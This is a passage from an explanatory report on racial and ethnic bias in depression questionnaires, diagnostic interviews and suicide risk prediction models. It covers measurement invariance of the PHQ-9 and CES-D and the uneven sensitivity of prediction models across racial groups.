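The survey has no separate rate for African immigrants because it classified every Black respondent without recent Caribbean origins as African American. Iheduru-Anderson, Akanegbu and colleagues (2026) note in *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults* that these immigrants often understand distress differently from Western psychiatric models, so standard methods may not capture their depression well. A race-specific cutoff for "Black" patients would apply to all of these groups, even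 though the base rate in one may be twice that in another.

### Possible explanations for the lower rate

Researchers often call the low rate of major depression among Black Americans a paradox, because they face more discrimination and poverty, which are both risk factors for depression.

One possibility is that the difference is real and that something, such as a strong sense of racial identity, protects Black Americans. The main evidence that the difference is real is that surveys have found it for three decades, in teenagers as well as adults. But the surveys use similar questions, so they could share the same fault. The evidence that racial identity is protective is also mixed. Esie found that some aspects of it may not protect US-born adults of Caribbean descent.

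Symptom scores fit the expectation about hardship better. *Disparities in Reproductive Aging and Midlife Health between Black and White women* describes a long-running study in which 27.4% of Black women and 22.3% of White women had high scores on the CES-D. The difference disappeared after researchers adjusted for education, money problems, health, social support and stress.

Another possibility is that Black respondents are less willing to admit to symptoms. *Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression* suggests that the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" may discourage some older women from admitting to them, but did not test this. But general reluctance should also lower questionnaire scores, and Black adults' scores are not lower. Reluctance could explain the pattern only if it affected answers to diagnostic questions more than answers to questionnaire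 items about much the same symptoms.

Household surveys may also underestimate depression among Black adults because they leave out prisoners, a disproportionate number of whom are Black, but this omission is probably too small to explain the gap. If 2% of Black adults were in prison and half of them were depressed, including them would raise the 2023 rate for Black adults from 6.5% to only about 7.4%.

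Non-response is harder to rule out. The 2022 survey that used the PHQ-8 had a response rate of 47.7%, and nobody knows how depressed the other adults were. Studies that recruit less systematically can be even less representative. In a pandemic study, *The mental health burden of racial and ethnic minorities*, 16% of Black and 13% of White participants in the United States screened positive on a two-item version of the PHQ-9, but Black people made up only 3% of the American participants.

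### The impairment criterion

The remaining explanation is that the diagnostic questions miss more depression in Black adults. The DSM requires that symptoms cause distress or interfere with life, but two influential American surveys, including the National Comorbidity Survey, counted symptoms only if people had consulted a professional about them or said that the symptoms interfered with their lives.

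Coyne and Marcus (2006), in *Health Disparities in Care for Depression Possibly Obscured*, examined how this rule affects racial comparisons. They used a 1999 national survey of 30,801 adults, 4,286 of them African American. Interviewers asked a short set of diagnostic questions, then whether the problems interfered with the person's life "a lot", and whether the person had told a doctor, counsellor, member of the clergy or other professional about them. Coyne and Marcus recalculated the rate of depression under four definitions. In the table, a ratio above 1 means a higher rate among White and other respondents than among African Americans.

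| Definition of depression | Ratio of rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 1.13 | 0.95–1.35 |
| Symptoms that interfere a lot | 1.29 | 1.01–1.65 |
| Symptoms, and the person told a professional | 1.64 | 1.26–2.13 |
| Symptoms, and either of the above | 1.43 | 1.14–1.78 |

When depression was defined by symptoms alone, the difference between racial groups was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clear when the definition also required people to have sought care or been impaired, and adjusting for age, sex and income barely changed this result. The care requirement had the larger effect. It excludes depressed people who never sought help, so a group with poor access to care appears to need less care than it does.

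The effect of self-reported impairment is harder to interpret. Coyne and Marcus suggest that African American respondents may judge the effects of their symptoms differently or attribute their difficulties to circumstances related to race. The result is also hard to reconcile with the later finding that depressed Black adults are more impaired.

But this rule can't explain the newer figures. SAMHSA's definition of an episode lists only symptoms, and the White rate in 2023 was still 1.4 times the Black rate.

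SAMHSA's definition still requires the person to report low mood or loss of interest, and a British study suggests that this may matter. In *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026) looked for any history of depression among 502,140 people in UK Biobank, a volunteer health study. Using interview-style questions, participants' own reports and medical records, they found one in 24.1% of White participants and 15.1% of Black participants. Among people with a history of depression, Black participants had 0.55 times the odds of reporting prolonged sadness and 0.63 times the odds of reporting prolonged loss of interest. They were more likely to fit a pattern of mainly physical symptoms.

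If depression without reported sadness is more common in some groups, diagnostic interviews will miss more depression in those groups. The British evidence that it is more common is suggestive at best. Black participants left more questions unanswered, including those on tiredness and weight change, which are among the relevant physical symptoms. Most were also born outside the UK, so the results may not apply to African Americans. Whether tiredness and poor sleep without low mood should count as depression is also partly a matter of definition.

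### Missed and mistaken diagnoses

A diagnosis of depression appears in a medical record only if the patient sees a clinician who recognises the illness. *Help seeking at the intersection of race and age*, a study of 35,033 American adults with a depressive episode in the past year, found that, compared with White adults, Black adults had half the odds of thinking they needed care and 0.62 times the odds of getting it. Among adults with any mental illness, 38.5% of Black adults and 57.9% of White adults received treatment in 2024, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025).

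In Brazil, diagnoses of depression differ between Black and White adults more than symptoms do. In *Racial Inequality in the Prevalence of Symptom-Based Depression Versus Self-Reported Medical Diagnosis*, Caldeira, da Silva and colleagues (2025) used a 2019 national survey of 87,187 adults and included people who described themselves as brown in the Black group. Similar shares of Black and White adults scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 (11.0% and 10.6%), but only 8.6% of Black adults reported a medical diagnosis of depression, compared with 12.5% of White adults. Among women who scored 10 or more, 33.5% of Black women and 41.7% of White women reported a diagnosis.

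Lack of access to doctors is probably not the whole reason. After adjustment for socioeconomic factors, Black adults' odds of having a diagnosis were still 0.77 times those of White adults. Among Black adults who had recently received medical care, the gap between symptoms and diagnoses was wider than average, at 4.5 percentage points. However, the PHQ-9 covers only two weeks, while a diagnosis can be years old. Someone whose treatment worked will have a diagnosis and a low score, which may be more common among White Brazilians because they have better access to care. But a model trained on these diagnoses would show label bias, because it would estimate that White adults are 45% more likely to be depressed when the two groups' symptom scores are almost the same.

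Clinicians can also recognize that a patient is ill but diagnose the wrong illness. *Misconceptions of Depression in African Americans* cites earlier research that reported a great deal of misdiagnosis among African Americans. A longstanding concern is that clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients who have a mood disorder. Severe depression and bipolar disorder can both cause hallucinations or delusions, and the DSM allows a schizophrenia diagnosis only when psychosis is not limited to periods of depression or mania. A clinician who sees a suspicious, withdrawn patient and asks too little about mood can easily mistake a mood disorder for schizophrenia. The patient may then receive the wrong treatment, and any researcher who uses the record will count that person as not depressed. It is hard to say how often this happens because finding out requires a second, more reliable diagnosis.

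### Doubts about the reference standard

The same difficulty affects every study that tests a questionnaire against diagnoses. In the earlier example, a clinic had 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, and the questionnaire flagged 220 people, 85 of them correctly. If the clinic served two groups of this size, the questionnaire could work equally well in both and still appear less accurate in one. In the first group, the interviewers recognise all 100 cases, and the questionnaire's positive predictive value is 39%. In the second, they miss 30 of the 100, including about 25 people whom the questionnaire flagged. Researchers will count those 25 as false alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to be only 27%. They may conclude that the questionnaire exaggerates depression in the second group, and any cutoff they calculate from these diagnoses will reflect the same error.

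Better interviews help only partly. Many national comparisons by race use scripted questions. Semi-structured interviews rely more on the clinician's judgment, which is the source of mistaken schizophrenia diagnoses.

When a questionnaire and an interview disagree, it is often unclear which is right. Moazen-Zadeh and Assari (2016), in *Depressive Symptoms Predict Major Depressive Disorder after 15 Years among Whites*, used data on 2,205 White and 1,156 Black adults who answered part of the CES-D in 1986 and completed a diagnostic interview in 2001. Higher scores predicted later major depression in White adults but not in Black adults. The questionnaire may have picked up more passing distress in Black adults, or the interview may have missed more of their depression. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and 15 years is a long time to expect a prediction to hold.

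*Rates of Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder in Black and White* (2024) provides a more direct comparison. It reports on new mothers in Pittsburgh who scored 10 or more on the EPDS and then had a semi-structured interview. The interviews found major depression in 40% of the Black women and 35% of the White women, a difference that could be due to chance, so a positive screen was about as likely to mean major depression in either group. They found bipolar disorder in 19.2% of the Black women and 11.5% of the White women. Because only women who screened positive were interviewed, the study cannot show whether the EPDS missed more depressed women in one group than in the other.

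## Do depression questionnaires measure the same thing in every group?

Diagnostic interviews can be wrong, so researchers also test questionnaires without using diagnoses, by checking whether answers to the items relate to one another in the same way in different groups. The PHQ-9 has mostly done well on these tests. Results for the CES-D are mixed, and a widely used questionnaire for children did badly.

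### Measurement invariance

The tests start from a simple model of how a person answers an item such as "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless":

item response = intercept + loading × depression + error

Depression here means a person's true level, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept is the expected answer when depression is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises with each unit of depression, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if the intercepts, the loadings and the typical size of the errors are the same in every group. Equally depressed people then have the same expected score, regardless of group.

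Adding up the items gives a similar equation for the total. In this invented example, group A's expected total is 2 + 2 × depression. Group B has a lower intercept (0 + 2 × depression), and group C has a lower loading (2 + 1 × depression).

| Depression level | Group A | Group B: lower intercept | Group C: lower loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | 10 |

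A cutoff of 10 flags people in group A whose depression level is 4 or higher. People in group B score two points lower than equally depressed people in group A, so a cutoff of 8 fully corrects the difference. In group C, the gap grows as depression gets worse. A cutoff of 6 would match group A at level 4, but a clinic that used a cutoff of 18 to find severe cases in group A would need a cutoff of 10 in group C. The scores also rank people in the wrong order, since someone at level 6 in group C scores 8 while someone at level 4 in group A scores 10. And because group C's scores rise more slowly with depression, random error hides more of the difference between ill and well people, which no cutoff can correct.

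To test for invariance, researchers first check that the same items cluster together in each group (configural invariance). They then force the loadings to be equal across groups (metric), then the intercepts (strong or scalar), then the size of the errors (strict), and see after each step how much worse the model fits the answers. PHQ-9 answers fall into four categories, so the models usually replace each intercept with thresholds, the points at which people move from one answer to the next.

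Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem in a single item, which equally depressed people from two groups tend to answer differently. DIF is uniform when the difference in their answers is the same at every level of depression, as with unequal intercepts, and non-uniform when the difference changes with the level of depression, as with unequal loadings.

Differential item functioning (DIF) in several items can cancel out in the total score. Gay, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale*, analysed CES-D answers from 347 adults with HIV. At the same estimated level of depression, White participants more readily reported feeling sad, feeling depressed and being unable to "get going", while Black participants more readily reported feeling that people disliked them. If, for example, White patients score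 0.2 points too high on each of the first three items and Black patients score 0.6 points too high on the last, the totals match and a shared cutoff works equally well for both groups, even though four items are biased. A shortened form that dropped only the last item would leave White patients' totals 0.6 points too high.

This was a small volunteer sample, but Gay and colleagues cite studies of people without HIV that found much the same pattern. The pattern also fits the British finding that Black participants with a history of depression were less likely to report prolonged sadness.

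### The PHQ-9

The largest of these PHQ-9 tests comes from HELIUS, a health study of Amsterdam residents. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) compared 23,182 adults of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. Scores differed widely between these groups. The share of women scoring 10 or more was 8.5% among those of Dutch origin, 9.9% among those of Ghanaian origin and 26.4% among those of Turkish origin.

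The questionnaire nevertheless passed every step, including strict invariance. The researchers also tested each item separately, counting it as biased if ethnicity explained at least 2% of the variation in answers that depression left unexplained. No item met that criterion. It also didn't matter whether Turkish participants answered in Turkish or Dutch, or whether Ghanaian participants answered in English or Dutch.

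The Amsterdam result may partly reflect a change to the questionnaire. The eighth PHQ-9 item asks about two opposite symptoms, moving slowly and being restless. People found this confusing in a trial run, so the HELIUS researchers split the item in two. An earlier Dutch study that used the original wording found that the item worked differently in Surinamese and Dutch men. Clinics generally use the original wording, so the Amsterdam result may not fully apply to them. HELIUS also had an overall response rate of only 28%, and Galenkamp and colleagues worry that people with the worst mental health or the weakest Dutch were less likely to take part.

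They conclude that the differences in scores reflect true differences in symptoms. That goes a little too far, because invariance tests can't detect a bias that changes the answers in the same way a lower level of depression would. Suppose everyone in one group plays down every symptom, answering as if their depression were one unit lower than it is. Each answer then equals intercept + loading × (depression − 1) + error. A group whose members really are one unit less depressed would give the same answers. The questionnaire would pass in both cases, and no analysis of the answers alone could tell the two groups apart.

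Interviews can help check the questionnaire results. One interview study in the Netherlands found depressive disorders in 4% of adults of Dutch origin, 7% of those of Moroccan origin and 15% of those of Turkish origin. PHQ-9 scores rank the groups in the same order. But Galenkamp and colleagues cite a study that found differential item functioning (DIF) in five of the interview's items, meaning that Turkish and Dutch respondents with the same level of depression tended to answer them differently.

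For the United States, Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, cite studies that support the PHQ-9 as a screening tool in White, Black, Asian and Latino Americans, and one that found only partial invariance among American Indian and Alaska Native adults. In their own study of 1,012 adults who identified with more than one racial or ethnic group, the PHQ-9 showed strict invariance between those who were part White and those who were not. This comparison is crude because it puts a person of Black and Asian descent in the same group as one of Latino and Native American descent.

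Age made a bigger difference than race in that study. The ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, had a loading of 0.90 among people born in 1997 or later, 0.69 among millennials, 0.47 among Generation X and 0.36 among baby boomers. Older adults were less likely to report such thoughts even when their other symptoms were severe. A clinic that relies on this item to spot suicide risk would therefore miss more older patients, and changing the cutoff for the total score would not help.

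### The CES-D

*Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the 12-Item Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale* (Assari and Moazen-Zadeh, 2016) tested a short CES-D in 3,570 African American and 891 White adults from the National Survey of American Life. In both groups, the items formed the same three clusters: positive feelings, negative feelings and problems with other people. But the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to its cluster, differed between the groups. For example, feeling hopeful about the future was a weaker indicator among Black adults.

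Much of the apparent contrast with the PHQ-9 in Amsterdam comes from the rules the researchers used. Assari and Moazen-Zadeh used a chi-square test of whether the loadings are *exactly* equal, which detects even trivial differences in a large sample. Galenkamp and colleagues used two measures of overall fit, CFI and RMSEA, and accepted equal loadings as long as CFI fell by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rose by no more than 0.015. The table shows the results of forcing the loadings to be equal in each study.

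| Questionnaire and sample | Chi-square for the difference | Fall in CFI | Rise in RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, HELIUS men | 350 (40 degrees of freedom) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| PHQ-9, HELIUS women | 681 (40 degrees of freedom) | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| CES-D, Black and White Americans | 50 (9 degrees of freedom) | None to two decimals | None to two decimals |

All three comparisons fail the strict chi-square test but pass the looser one. The CES-D study would have reported equal loadings under the Amsterdam rules. Galenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about which rules suit large samples or more than two groups.

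Unlike the PHQ-9, the CES-D includes items on whether people were unfriendly or disliked the respondent. Black adults tend to score higher on these items than White adults. A Black respondent who meets more hostility may be answering accurately, in which case the items partly measure other people's behaviour.

The CES-D also has positive items, such as "I was happy", which researchers score in reverse. Reverse scoring works best if happiness and sadness are near-opposites. *Positive and Negative Affect More Concurrent among Blacks than Whites* (Lankarani and Assari, 2017), a study of 5,921 adults, found a weaker inverse relationship between positive and negative feelings in Black adults than in White adults. A lack of happiness may therefore be a weaker sign of depression in Black adults.

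A reversal in the signs of factor loadings is also not evidence of a racial difference, though Lankarani and Assari cite it as one. Moazen-Zadeh and Assari reported that "I was happy" and "I enjoyed life" had loadings with opposite signs in Black and White adults (0.68 and −0.66 for the first item). But the direction of a factor in this kind of analysis is arbitrary, and software can reverse it without changing anything of substance. Nearly every other item's loading on that factor changed sign too, while the sizes stayed similar.

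### The Children's Depression Inventory

*Racial/Ethnic Differences in Youth Depression Indicators* (Vaughn-Coaxum, Mair and Weisz, 2015) analysed answers to the Children's Depression Inventory, a common questionnaire, from 2,335 White, Black, Latino and Asian youths, and found that 77% of the items were not equivalent across the groups. The total scores greatly exaggerated the differences between groups, and wrongly classed 29% of Latino, 23% of Black and 10% of Asian youths as having elevated symptoms. Adjusting the scores for differential item functioning (DIF) corrected these errors.

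The study checked the raw scores against adjusted scores from a statistical model, not against diagnoses. Those adjusted scores miss the same bias that any invariance test misses. Still, the errors are far too large for an oversensitive test to explain.

Here the shared cutoff flagged too many minority youths, so a race-specific cutoff would have to be higher for them, and some would no longer get a follow-up assessment. People who propose race-specific cutoffs often hope instead to find depression that a shared cutoff misses in minority patients.

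### Do scores predict depression equally well?

CES-D scores predicted major depression 15 years later in White but not Black adults, which seems to suggest that the scores had nothing to do with illness in Black adults. If so, equal loadings would mean little. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education and health, Moazen-Zadeh and Assari found that each standard deviation increase in CES-D score multiplied the odds of later depression by 1.48 in White adults (95% confidence interval 1.15–1.90) and by 0.92 in Black adults (0.64–1.34). The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, with a ratio of the two effects of 0.61 (0.38–0.97).

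Poor reliability does not explain the result, because the items were slightly more consistent with one another among Black adults (reliability 0.82) than among White adults (0.77). Antidepressants might explain some of it, since the study did not account for them. Even in White adults, the score only weakly predicted later depression (a correlation of 0.21).

One finding also suggests that the CES-D itself is not the cause. Assari (2017), in *Neuroticism Predicts Subsequent Risk of Major Depression for Whites but Not Blacks*, followed the same cohort for 25 years and found the same racial pattern with a different predictor, a three-item measure of the tendency to feel negative emotions. If two separate measures fail to predict later depression in the same group, the cause may lie in the later interviews, in who stayed in the study, or in how depression develops over decades. Only 847 White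 and 372 Black participants had the data needed for the 25-year analysis, little more than a third of the number in the 15-year analysis.

The evidence is more reassuring on whether a score reflects current depression, which is what matters for screening. *Ethnic Variation in the Cross-sectional Association between Domains of Depressive Symptoms* (Assari and Moazen-Zadeh, 2016) compared CES-D scores with interview diagnoses in the National Survey of American Life. Each extra point was associated with 1.21 times the odds of a depressive episode in the past year among Black adults and 1.19 times among White adults. For an episode in the past month, the odds ratio was 1.21 in both groups.

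The same data give a rough test for a constant shift in scores between the groups. At the same CES-D score, Black adults had 1.12 times the odds of a past-year episode that White adults had, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.76. Each additional point multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so the best estimate is that Black adults' scores are less than one point too low. But the interval also allows for scores that are about two points too high or three points too low, which are large errors when the average score was 7.6. The test also assumes that the interviews were equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful.

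The link between symptoms and diagnosis can also vary with age. *Are Distressed Black Women Also Depressed*, a study of 328 Black women in Nashville, found that more depressive symptoms were associated with a much higher risk of chronic major depression in middle-aged and older women, but with only a minimal risk in young women.

### Symptoms and social risk

The studies so far assume that an underlying level of depression produces the symptoms. In network models, symptoms instead influence one another. Poor sleep, for example, can cause exhaustion, which makes it hard to concentrate. *Rethinking Group Differences in Psychopathology Networks* (Park, Borsboom and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to PHQ-9 answers from 23,689 HELIUS participants. Its model separately estimates how strongly each pair of symptoms goes together and each symptom's *activation*, meaning how readily it appears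 when the other symptoms are absent.

The researchers gave every participant a score for accumulated social risk, which combined money problems, work, education, discrimination, health and habits such as smoking. They then compared the higher-risk half with the lower-risk half. The links between symptoms were broadly similar in the two halves, although with so many participants a strict test could still detect small differences. Activation was higher in the higher-risk half for eight of the nine symptoms. After correction for multiple tests, the increase was clear for three: low mood, loss of interest and slowed or restless movement. Activation was lower in the higher-risk half for sleep problems, but that result reversed when the researchers assumed that the links were identical in both halves.

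This suggests that people under more strain report more symptoms mainly because the symptoms start more easily, and much less because the symptoms fit together differently. The finding doesn't show that social risk explains the ethnic differences in Amsterdam. Park and colleagues only describe those differences, noting that participants of non-Dutch origin had more risk and more symptoms. The risk score also partly reflects ethnicity, because it includes difficulty with the Dutch language and cultural distance, and participants of Dutch origin were automatically counted as having neither. And because the study measured everything at one time, depression may have caused some of the risk, as when a depressed person loses a job.

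Even so, the study raises a problem for correcting scores by group. Higher activation looks much like a higher intercept, since both raise scores without changing how symptoms relate to one another. But a higher intercept means that people report more symptoms than their depression warrants, while higher activation may mean that hard circumstances give them more symptoms. Raising the cutoff for a poorer group would be right in the first case, but in the second it would withhold help from people who have more symptoms because their lives are harder.

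### What a different cutoff could correct

A different cutoff can fully correct only one of these patterns, a constant shift in the total score. To set that cutoff, a clinic would need to know how many points the shift is. Invariance tests can't measure the shift, because a group that understates all its symptoms looks the same as a group that is less depressed. The number would have to come from outside the questionnaire, usually from interviews.

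If loadings differ between groups, a new cutoff can make the groups match at one level of depression but will leave them unequal at others. It also cannot make a weak item more informative. Rewriting or dropping the item could address the problem, and unlike a DIF adjustment or a race-specific cutoff, neither would require knowing the patient's race.

A race-specific cutoff is also a poor fix for bias in a single item, even when it corrects the group average. Suppose the CES-D item about being disliked inflates Black patients' scores by one point on average, and a clinic raises their cutoff from 16 to 17 to compensate. A Black patient who scores 16 would then screen negative even if that item added nothing to their score.

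## How well do suicide and depression risk models work for different racial groups?

Models that predict suicide attempts from health records have ranked patients about equally well in most racial groups. Models that predict suicide deaths did worse for some groups in the largest early test, but so few people in those groups died by suicide that the size of the gap is very uncertain. A model that predicts depression from smartphone data performed very poorly in all groups.

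A typical suicide risk model combines a patient's answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire with age, diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and past suicide attempts, and estimates the risk of a suicide attempt or death in the 90 days after a visit. The health system then chooses a threshold, often a percentile. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags the 10% of visits with the highest estimated risk. Researchers have built similar models for postpartum depression, and others that use clinicians' notes, but the largest racial comparisons come from suicide models that use coded records.

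### The 2021 study of suicide deaths

Yates Coley and colleagues raised this question in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models* (2021). They collected records of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 patients in seven American health systems. Of these patients, 768 died by suicide within 90 days of a visit. Many had several visits in that period, so 3,143 visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days.

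Coley's team built two models on the visits of half the patients and tested them on the other half. One was a logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn that a predictor matters more in one group than in another. Both included race as a predictor. The team expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it wasn't, according to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

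| Recorded race or ethnicity | Visits preceding a suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

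Sensitivity differed even more. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the logistic regression flagged 62.2% of White patients' visits that preceded a suicide (95% confidence interval 59.2–65.0%), but 10.0% of Black patients' (0–23.0%). The random forest flagged 52.8% for White patients and 6.7% for Black patients (0–16.7%).

The figures for Black patients are based on very little data. The 65 visits in the table come from both halves of the dataset, so the test half had only about 30. Sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% match 3 and 2 flagged visits out of 30. The dataset had about four visits for every suicide (3,143 ÷ 768), so the 65 visits represent about 16 people, perhaps eight of them in the test half. The 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients represent about five people in the whole dataset. The gap between Black and White patients is probably too wide to be due to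 chance alone, but a confidence interval based on so few people is not very reliable.

The study's AUCs suggest that the models failed Black and Native patients in different ways, though summaries usually say just that they failed both groups. For Native patients, the logistic regression ranked visits by risk only slightly better than chance. For Black patients, it ranked them fairly well (AUC 0.775) but flagged almost none of the visits that were followed by suicide.

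### What a new threshold can and cannot fix

The shared threshold may explain much of the result for Black patients. Their visits were followed by suicide about a fifth as often as White patients' visits. A model with race as an input can learn this difference and lower its estimates for Black patients. A visit could then rank near the top among Black patients but still fall outside the top 10% overall.

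Coley and colleagues therefore also tried a separate threshold for each racial group. NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color* reports that this raised sensitivity in some cases and lowered it in others. One would expect mixed results if, for example, each group's threshold were the 90th percentile of its own scores. A group with mostly low scores would get a lower threshold than before, while a group with mostly high scores would get a higher one and lose some correct alerts.

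How much a new threshold can achieve depends on how well the model ranks people by risk. The table below gives a rough idea, under the assumption that scores for visits that preceded a suicide and scores for other visits follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Suicides found by flagging the top 10% of the group's visits | Visits to flag to find 62% of suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.828 (White patients) | 52% | 15% |
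| 0.775 (Black patients) | 42% | 22% |
| 0.599 (Native patients) | 18% | 48% |
| 0.5 (chance) | 10% | 62% |

A health system would have to flag almost half of all Native patients' visits to find the same share of suicides among Native patients as among White patients. Lowering the threshold flags more patients but doesn't change how the model ranks them, so flagging a high-risk patient whom the model has ranked low means also flagging everyone ranked higher.

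A lower threshold would identify more suicides among Black patients, but it would produce many false alarms because suicide was rare among them. If a health system flagged the top 10% of Black patients' visits by predicted risk and found 42% of suicides, about one flagged visit in 4,300 would precede a suicide. For White patients in Coley's study, the figure was roughly one in 600.

NEI warns that separate thresholds could expose low-risk people to unnecessary and intrusive interventions. The severity of this harm depends on what happens after an alert. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, note that current systems prompt a clinician to assess the patient further. They consider the models too imprecise to justify coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds, and add that interventions such as police "wellness" checks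 may harm some groups more than others.

### Models that predict suicide attempts

Health systems were not using the models in Coley's study. Kaiser Permanente's clinics used models that predict suicide attempts, and an audit of the Washington State model found no racial disparities in performance, according to *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021).

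Suicide attempts are much easier to study than suicide deaths because they are more common. Shortreed, Coley and colleagues used data from seven health systems over the same period as the 2021 study and added mental health visits to general doctors. After visits to mental health specialists, attempts were about 28 times as common as deaths. In the test data, an attempt followed roughly 2,100 specialist visits by Black patients and 350 by Native patients. There were so few suicide deaths among Black, Native and Pacific Islander patients that the researchers didn't calculate confidence intervals for them.

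A logistic regression with fewer than 100 predictors predicted suicide attempts with an AUC between 0.830 and 0.861 in every recorded racial and ethnic group. More complex models with about 1,500 predictors raised the AUC by at most 0.011. So if a model performs badly in one group, a more complex algorithm is unlikely to fix it.

Santiago Papini and colleagues found a similar pattern in Northern California, according to Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023). They tested an existing model on 1,408,682 visits by 254,777 Kaiser patients, 1,408 of whom attempted suicide. The AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups. But at a specificity of 95%, sensitivity ranged from 28% (22–36%) among Native patients to 48% (35–60%) among Pacific Islanders. Native patients had the highest rate of attempts, three times the average, and the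 model missed the largest share of their attempts. The headline's claim that the model "performs well" across races therefore describes how it ranks patients by risk more accurately than it describes the alerts it would produce.

Other studies also report similar accuracy for Black and White patients. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9 Modified for Teens* found an AUC of 0.79 (0.76–0.83) for Black adolescents and 0.82 (0.79–0.85) for White adolescents. This is fairly strong evidence, since 200 of the Black adolescents had attempted suicide. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients With Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Who Received Opioids* found comparable error rates and calibration in the two groups.

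*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* reports a live test of a Vanderbilt University model, with less even results across racial groups. In the highest-risk band, clinicians would have to screen 373 White patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide, but only 176 Black patients. Black patients in that band were therefore about twice as likely to make an attempt. If their estimated risks were similar to those of White patients, the model was underestimating the risk to Black patients. But the band covers a range of scores, so the Black patients in it may have had higher scores.

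### Tests in other health systems

Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* and did not find the poor result for Native patients seen in 2021. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and used the records of 16,835 adults at a federal health facility in the Southwest, including 324 who had attempted suicide and 37 who had died by suicide. One model came from Vanderbilt and the other from the Mental Health Research Network, the group of health systems behind the studies by Coley and Shortreed.

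| Measure | Network model | Vanderbilt model | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for attempts within 90 days | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.66 (0.63–0.70) |
| AUC for deaths within 90 days | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) | 0.63 (0.46–0.80) | 0.48 |
| Visits to evaluate per visit preceding an attempt, at the sensitivity of existing screening | 50 | 172 | 39 |

Health records can evidently predict suicidal behaviour in at least one Native population. The comparison with Coley's AUC of 0.599 isn't exact, because Haroz and colleagues included most kinds of visits, and it is easier to rank people by suicide risk when many of them have no mental illness than when all of them are psychiatric patients.

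Both models needed recalibration before their estimated risks matched the actual rates. Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because it relied more on counts of billing and administrative codes, which depend on how each hospital works. For example, body mass index was the model's third most important predictor at Vanderbilt but ranked 810th here. The network's model was also no more efficient than existing screening at the same sensitivity, as the last row shows. But clinicians could lower its threshold to find more cases, whereas the screening rule had a single fixed setting and had missed every death.

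Differences between hospitals can matter as much as differences between racial groups. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested the network's models on 755,322 visits at a Massachusetts health system. White patients made 84.5% of the visits, yet the primary care model's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.81 among Apache patients.

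Josselyn and colleagues then trained new models on the Massachusetts data, comparing older methods such as random forests with deep learning. The older methods usually ranked patients better, with AUCs of up to 0.80 in primary care and 0.98 in mental health clinics. The 0.98 may be too high because the researchers split the data by visit, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

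The researchers also report that the models were unfair to Black patients, with a sensitivity of zero in some tests. But the primary care test set contained only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%. The mental health set contained twelve such patients. The researchers acknowledge the small numbers, but their fairness ratios still mean very little for Black patients.

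The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, not the total number of visits in the dataset. If a model's true sensitivity is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points with 12 independent cases, 18 points with 30 and 7 points with 200. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits with mental health or self-harm diagnoses* reports similar performance across racial groups, but only 899 of its 2,069,170 visits preceded a suicide. In a small group with only a few of those deaths, the study could easily have missed a large difference.

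### Possible causes of the gaps

The small number of deaths makes training harder as well as testing. White patients made about two thirds of the visits that preceded a suicide in Coley's study, and Black patients made 2%. A model that maximizes accuracy across the whole population will mostly reflect the warning signs that are common in White patients. If Native patients have different warning signs, the training data included only about ten visits that could show them.

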